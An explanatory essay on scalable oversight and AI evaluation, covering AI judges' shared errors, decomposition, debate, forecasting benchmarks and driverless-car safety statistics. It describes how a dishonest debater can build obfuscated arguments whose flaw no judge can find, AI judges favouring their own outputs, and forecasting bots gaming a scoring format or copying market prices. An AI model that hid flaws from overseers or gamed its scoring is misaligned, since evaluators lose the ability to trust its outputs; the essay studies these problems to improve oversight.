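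Developers usually justify an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people, but the result depends on which people they ask. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups were apparently rating different things.

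Disagreement among human raters can also make an AI judge look better than it is. When three raters split over an answer, their combined label is close to arbitrary, so nobody can match it reliably. Human agreement then falls low enough for a mediocre judge to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that the usual practice of pooling human labels often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people when raters disagree.

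### When judge and model make the same mistakes

AI judges tend to favour their own answers. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Using a different model as the judge could avoid this, but that model may miss the same errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

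To test whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Counting agreements isn't enough, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An existing measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond this:

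k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. k is 0 when the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges because both tend to give the right answers. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy.

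The problem may grow as models improve. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found the same for larger and more accurate models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

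Shared mistakes limit what even a well-calibrated developer can get from an AI judge. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions as precisely as 1,000 expert answers would reveal it. An AI judge can mark as many questions as the developer likes for free, and the developer uses a smaller set of expert answers to correct its bias. The model and the judge are each right 80% of the time. The number of expert answers the developer still needs depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

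| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge also makes | Expert answers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 625 |
| One fifth (unrelated mistakes) | 735 |
| Half | 859 |
| All | 1,000 |

The judge has the same accuracy in every row, but in the last row it is useless because it approves everything the model does. The best-case saving approaches one half only when the judge and the model are both nearly always right and never wrong together. This fits the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for judges no more accurate than the model they judge. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

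The same reasoning applies to reviewers who look for faults. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 90% of them. Adding a second reviewer that also catches 90%, but misses four fifths of what the first one misses, leaves 8% of the faults undiscovered. Adding a much weaker reviewer instead, one that catches only 60% but has unrelated blind spots, leaves 4%. So people may still be useful for evaluating a system that has surpassed them, provided they notice faults that the AI reviewer misses.

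People and AI models currently make partly different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The mistakes of Sonnet and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.60 with each other and 0.41 with people's mistakes.

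However, it isn't always clear whether to believe the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, models and ways to measure confidence. Even the best rule for choosing between person and model in each case scored on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two throughout, because the models' confidence was too poor a guide to when they were wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) got better results from combining people and models than from either alone, but only on one kind of task, fact-checking.

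AI help can also make people's errors more like the AI's, which makes people less useful as judges. In one of Shi and colleagues' methods, Sonnet offered up to three answers with reasons, and people chose among them. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. A second method, in which Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, had a similar result. People did better with help on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the drop. The study compared groups without running a controlled trial, so something other than the help may explain part of the drop.

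On one set of questions about whether models were lying, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. People choosing from the list picked the right answer in only 11% of those cases, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

How appropriately people trust an AI assistant seems to depend on what it shows them. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Leike's bug report is closer to showing evidence, because a reviewer can run the input and see whether the program fails.

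## Can a hard judgment be split into parts people can check?

A bug report is easy to confirm because people only have to check one line instead of the whole code base. Decomposition does this systematically by splitting a judgment that is too hard to make at once into smaller ones that people can make reliably.

Repeatedly splitting a question produces a tree of smaller questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The question splits into which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits into construction and maintenance, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Each question at the bottom of the tree is one that a single person can answer. Someone then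 combines the answers back up the tree, using the figures for comparable projects to estimate the construction cost, adding maintenance, and so on.

For this to work, people have to answer the small questions correctly, and correct small answers have to produce a correct large one.

### From amplification to book summaries

Christiano and colleagues used such trees in a training method called iterated amplification:

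1. A person takes a question and writes sub-questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of a model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, and the process starts again with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person gets only the easiest questions right. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out harder questions that split into easy ones, so nobody has to judge a hard answer as a whole.

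Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, then ask where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. However, a short program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show that people can split real questions. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level, because each right answer depends on several right answers from the level below.

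*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research organisation Ought, tested whether people could judge a claim by checking the argument for it in steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with sub-claims, each supported by short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review assessed one step at a time, such as whether the quotations supported a sub-claim. A claim passed only if every step passed.

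Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the tree, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgments, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film's activists were in high school. This seemed to fit the quotations, in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, and no short quotation included enough of them to make that clear.

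*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one remained. People compared the model's summaries at different stages of this process, and training favoured the ones they preferred. They judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it condensed, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

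For the final test, people read 40 popular new books in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but human summaries were much better on average. The whole-book summaries also scored well below those at any lower level, because mistakes in lower-level summaries carried over into the higher ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person comparing the summary with the same passage might well have approved it.

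Other losses had no single source. The summaries often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues point out that hints of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even when together they are a main theme of the book. Current models can take in a whole novel at once without this kind of splitting, but a person with ten minutes to judge the summary still needs it.

### Rubrics

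A common way to split up a hard judgment today is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items that experts write for a particular task. In PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Each paper has a rubric of about 100 to 2,000 items, and a submission's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies.

An AI judge usually does the marking, and it does better with fewer items at a time. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 mark a PaperBench submission on 116 items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with experts was 0.60 when one run marked every item and 0.79 when separate runs each marked a share. Giving the single run as much computation as all the separate runs combined didn't help.

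However, giving the judge one item per run worked less well than giving it groups of 32 (0.73 against 0.86), perhaps because neighbouring items help to explain each other. The benefit of splitting also depends on the judge. On 22 standard questions about bias in clinical trials, splitting helped the small Haiku 4.5 model but not the stronger ones, which could already handle 22 questions at once.

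Akinwande and colleagues did not test whether the total score tracks the quality of the whole, and agreement on single items doesn't show that it does. The book summaries suggest it may not, since good ratings for the parts went with worse ratings for the whole. A submission that satisfies 95 of 100 equally weighted items scores 95%, but its main result may be worthless if one of the five failed items required the agent to keep the test data out of training.

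Experts can avoid this by making some items essential, as in the clinical-trial questions. Fixed rules turn the 22 answers into an overall verdict, and a high risk of bias in one area makes the overall risk high, however good the rest of the trial is. But the experts have to know in advance which failures are serious enough to outweigh everything else.

### A hundred steps

Requiring every part to pass has a drawback, because a judge's chance of making a mistake grows with the number of parts. If a judge is right about each of 100 steps 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

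With less reliable judges, even much shorter sound arguments often fail. Ought's trees had about four steps each, and 10 of the 24 true claims passed. We would expect that result if judges accepted each sound step independently about 81% of the time. At that rate, a sound 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time.

Rechecking helps a great deal when judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three judges, each 99% accurate, assess every step and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong, which happens on about 0.03% of steps. The chance of judging all 100 steps correctly rises from 37% with one judge to 97% with three.

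Shared mistakes undo most of this. Suppose half of each judge's mistakes are on steps that mislead everyone, such as a misleading quotation. Then extra judges can correct only the other half:

| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Three judges | Any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 37% | 97% | Approaches 100% |
| Half shared | 37% | 60% | At most 61% |
| All shared | 37% | 37% | 37% |

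AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so asking several of them may help less than the top row suggests. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker makes practically no mistakes on single steps and can therefore reliably check proofs with millions of steps.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Some judgments split into too many steps for anyone to check them all. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to solve this by pointing the judge to the weak step. But when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate (*Debate update*, 2020). They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

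Logic gives the simplest example. Suppose Alice is debating Bob and has to defend a statement F that both know is false. She picks a statement A that, as far as either of them can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic. So exactly one claim is false, but Bob can't tell which.

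Alice can split each of these claims in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows that the argument fails, but he and Alice each have about a one in a thousand chance of picking the false claim.

The same problem arises with large numbers. Dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 7,020. If 8,633 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so it must have smaller factors, although this calculation doesn't show what they are. Anyone can find the factors of 8,633 by searching. For a suitable 600-digit number, both debaters can use the same kind of test to learn that factors exist, but neither can find them. Alice can still claim that there are no factors below some number X and none above it, and Bob knows only that at least one of these claims is false.

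A judge could perhaps learn to distrust that pattern. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest arguments were long and intricate too. Debaters had written about 30 claims in each of two honest trees, with less than half of each tree complete. A judge who samples steps could easily miss the difference between an honest argument, in which every step is right, and an obfuscated one, in which almost every step is. An expert may know from long experience which answer to trust but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

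If the argument is small enough, an AI judge can check all of it. But a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would still raise about ten false alarms among the 1,024 claims, alongside the one real flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be limited to arguments that are small compared with the available computation, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. Amplification has the same weakness, because its tree can include sub-questions that the model can't answer.

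### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who argues for an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely it is to be right. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
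3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. The person's judgment settles this at the end. Before then, she can also gain by predicting a mismatch between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

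Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says this and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say that 90% is too low. She then gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

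Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average gains with effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can still win if she can answer all of her own sub-claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the whole. Specifically, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

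If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, because in the worst case a 1% chance of error at each step makes it certain that some step is wrong. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but one hundred-millionth when ρ is 100, which is too small to be useful for training.

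Under this method, Bob can still defeat false unstable arguments, but true ones may lose as well. Barnes objected in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that this leaves the original problem unsolved, since she had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Her objection seems right for arguments in which every step matters, but it has less force where many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion.

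Those pieces have to be independent, however, and Brown-Cohen and Irving question if a human judge could tell whether they are. If ten drug studies relied on the same faulty instrument, that one fault could invalidate all ten. Irving also says that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The original proof had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The corrected proof's bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only for trees that split into a few parts at a time.

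An early attempt to train models this way had little success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages. Bob's probabilities didn't steadily improve, and Alice's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches, but don't consider their results a refutation. The debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. Alice's arguments were also too incoherent to test whether Bob could cope with a cunning Alice.

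### When quality lies in the fit

If two teams dig a tunnel from opposite ends, inspectors may find each team's work perfect, and the two halves may still not meet. The inspectors can also check whether the halves line up, but a plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, and knowing which ones do may be much of what makes a good strategist. A chess rubric that rewards keeping pieces would penalize a winning queen sacrifice.

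Judgments of taste pose the same difficulty. In one of the film reviews that Ought used, a paragraph makes clear that the critic likes the film, although no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. A judge who sees the sentences one by one therefore has little evidence to combine into a verdict.

Judging research direction may be even harder. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau proposes a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different but valid proof, so checking its steps won't show whether it is the one in the textbook. The judge has to decide which proof a textbook would be likely to use, and Pfau finds it unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

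Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about complex tasks. They point out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that amplification gives the model something to learn even if splitting a question helps only a little. But people in an organisation can talk to each other and share years of context, unlike judges who see one step each. An evaluator also needs a correct verdict, so a slight improvement may not be enough.

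Even in the transit example, someone at the top of the tree has to weigh cost against usefulness and risk. Splitting the judgment gives that person better information, but they must still judge the whole. The city could instead learn from how such systems turn out, but Christiano and colleagues put the delay for each new result at ten years.

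## Can real-world results replace expert judgment?

Outcome measurement means scoring a system by what happens when people use its output or by whether its predictions come true. Evaluators don't have to follow the system's reasoning, because the score depends only on the output and what happens. For example, a city that can't judge a transit plan as a whole can still count the passengers once the trains are running.

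Forecasting is the clearest case. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it hard to say what "expert" meant. Reading their arguments couldn't settle who was right. Tetlock later collected experts' predictions and scored them against events. The Good Judgment Project, a separate effort that began in 2011, scored forecasts by volunteers who were mostly amateurs. Those with the best records became known as superforecasters.

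Outcomes can also expose bad forecasts that come with good arguments. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about scientific advances made after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical route from four options 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen at all 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Newer models may do better, but an expert who read only GPT-5.4's account of the science could easily have overrated its forecasts.

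### What makes a score fair

The forecaster has to commit to a claim before the event. For example, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. No model could have learned the results in training, because the matches hadn't happened yet.

The event also has to be defined unambiguously, which is difficult. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked a superforecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, her answer ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how she read the question. The forecasting site Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

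Checking probability estimates against real-world results takes many cases, because one result is weak evidence of whether an estimate was right. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance may have judged the odds perfectly even if it doesn't happen.

Finally, the forecaster must not be able to influence the scoring. Metaculus found that some developers' bots raised their scores on numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people entering forecasts by hand couldn't easily do. Metaculus then changed the format of those questions. It is worse if the forecaster can influence the event itself. If banks consult an AI system before lending to a company, the system's forecast that the company will go bankrupt may help cause the bankruptcy.

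### The Brier score

A common way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Here is a forecaster's record on three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on Saturday? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the home team win? | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |
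| Will the minister resign this month? | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.137. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. If the home team had won, the forecaster would have scored 0.07, so a different result in one match would have nearly halved the score.

A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should report what they really believe. Suppose they think an event has probability q but report p. They expect a squared gap of

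q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The expected score is the squared difference between the stated and believed probabilities, plus an amount the forecaster can't change. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound more confident.

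The score can measure forecasting ability beyond that of any human, because it compares forecasts with what actually happens. Suppose the best human forecasters can say only that each day has a 70% chance of rain. An AI system notices a pattern that no person can see, and correctly gives half the days a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Its expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, which is better than the human forecasters' 0.21. A person could not tell in advance which set of forecasts was better, but the scores would show it after enough days.

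Chance may still limit how accurate forecasts can get, since nobody can predict it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI scores will level off near the best human scores even if the measurement works perfectly.

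### ForecastBench

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. To compare forecasters, evaluators therefore have to give them the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the second approach. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices. The other half are market questions, such as "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events. Entrants usually see the site's current probability, called the market price.

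A group of 39 superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different questions since. To compare the two on market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score, where lower is better, from the forecaster's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A system that scored 0.07 on questions where the market scored 0.06 would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score, +0.01.

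In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

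A high p-value means only that the data don't show a clear difference between the two sides, which doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### A human baseline from 2024

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute had acknowledged that its statistical method for linking the two becomes less reliable over time.

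The age of the forecasts may matter less than it seems, at least on market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had faced an unusually easy or hard mix of questions, and correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small number of questions matters more, since the superforecasters' score is based on only 57. By August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, a lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters. If both sides' scores vary independently, and as much from question to question as the superforecasters' did, each side would need about 1,500 questions for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

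Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions is harder to answer. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and little time. The company says superforecasters do better in teams, and cites randomised trials. So the July result supports the claim that AI matches superforecasters working under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how AI would compare with a well-organised team.

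The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, still citing the July announcement as evidence.

### Copying the market

An entrant that sees the market price can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

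Dominus tested how much entrants' forecasts improve on the market price. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, no entrant, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown.

The test was stricter than this wording suggests. Dominus used adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the price on the day they were due, but the price in the prompts was from ten days earlier. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entrant could therefore beat the price in its prompt and still fail the test. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than copying the earlier price would have, though some were probably lucky. The later price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can look it up online.

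The market price helps weaker systems. ForecastBench reports scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, also finds that leading models add little to the price, and that superforecasters add much more.

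This doesn't refute the parity claim, since the superforecasters saw the prices too. But the price combines many people's judgments, so a system that stays close to it can earn a respectable score with little forecasting skill of its own. To measure that skill, an evaluator has to hide the price or score only the improvement on it.

Superforecasters may be able to improve on a market, but their measured lead can depend heavily on one event. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares them with a large betting site on 16 American elections. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. A Republican win there would have widened the gap. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance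 and the market 43%. If that candidate had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

### Lucky winners

When hundreds of systems compete, some will do well by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 entrants could plausibly be exactly as accurate as the market. If all 90 were, chance alone would make about two look significantly better than the market, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, which is some reason to take their results more seriously.

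Contests can also encourage developers to gamble. Honest probabilities give the best expected score, but a developer who cares only about finishing first may do better with extreme forecasts that will occasionally all come true. Rankings can therefore change a lot from one contest to the next. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions each season. Only four of the top ten from spring 2026, two people and two AI systems, were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

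Some successes are harder to attribute to luck. One founder told Alexander that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. A bettor with no skill, betting at fair odds, would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. If the story is accurate, luck is not a plausible explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similar.

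The usual safeguard is to choose the winners on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI forecasters.

### Professionals against bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The comparison avoids several of the complaints about ForecastBench because both sides answered the same questions in the same season and the professionals could work together.

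FutureEval uses logarithms instead of squared gaps. If an event happens, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). For example, if the bots gave the event 60% and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots would score about −29, or about +29 if the two probabilities were swapped.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest comparison on 1 December:

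| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability than the Pros to what actually happened. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least this much. Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

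More questions would help, but the tournament would need about 600 times as many for the Pros' lead to reach two standard errors, assuming the lead and the variation between questions stayed the same. A p-value of 0.935 puts the current lead at about a twelfth of a standard error. A tournament with 99 shared questions, as in spring, would need nearly 60,000.

Large gaps are much easier to detect. In the second quarter of 2025, 93 questions were enough to show that the Pros were ahead. If AI systems pull ahead by a similar margin, about a hundred questions should show that too, even if no Pro can follow how the systems reach their forecasts. Contrary to the breakdown thesis, ranking people and AI systems by outcomes is hardest when they are about equally good, and it gets easier again as the systems move further ahead.

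## When do real-world results come too late or say too little?

Forecasting tournaments yield hundreds of results within months. Driving is harder to score, because the result that matters most, a death, is very rare.

### No accidents so far

Suppose a surgeon has done 100 operations of a new kind and no patient has died. The true death rate could still be well above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of all 100 patients surviving would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A higher rate would produce such a record less often, and in that sense the record rules out rates above about 3%.

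More generally, if each trial has the same independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons with more than 30 cases. With ten cases, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact upper limit of 26%.

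*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

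That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, whatever the rate is. That would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and 88 billion at a tenth of it.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer a car is, the harder its safety is to measure. The breakdown thesis predicts something similar, but the cause here is different. Anyone can recognise a fatal crash, however well the car drives, but there are too few of them to measure the rate reliably.

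The shortage is worst when evaluators want to compare two superhuman systems. If one system has a death every billion miles and another every two billion, telling them apart with the same reliability would take about 37 billion miles from each. No developer could come close to that before release. After release, the two systems together could cover the distance in nine days if they did all the driving in America, which is nearly 3 trillion miles a year.

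### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes by September 2025. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stopped Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him.

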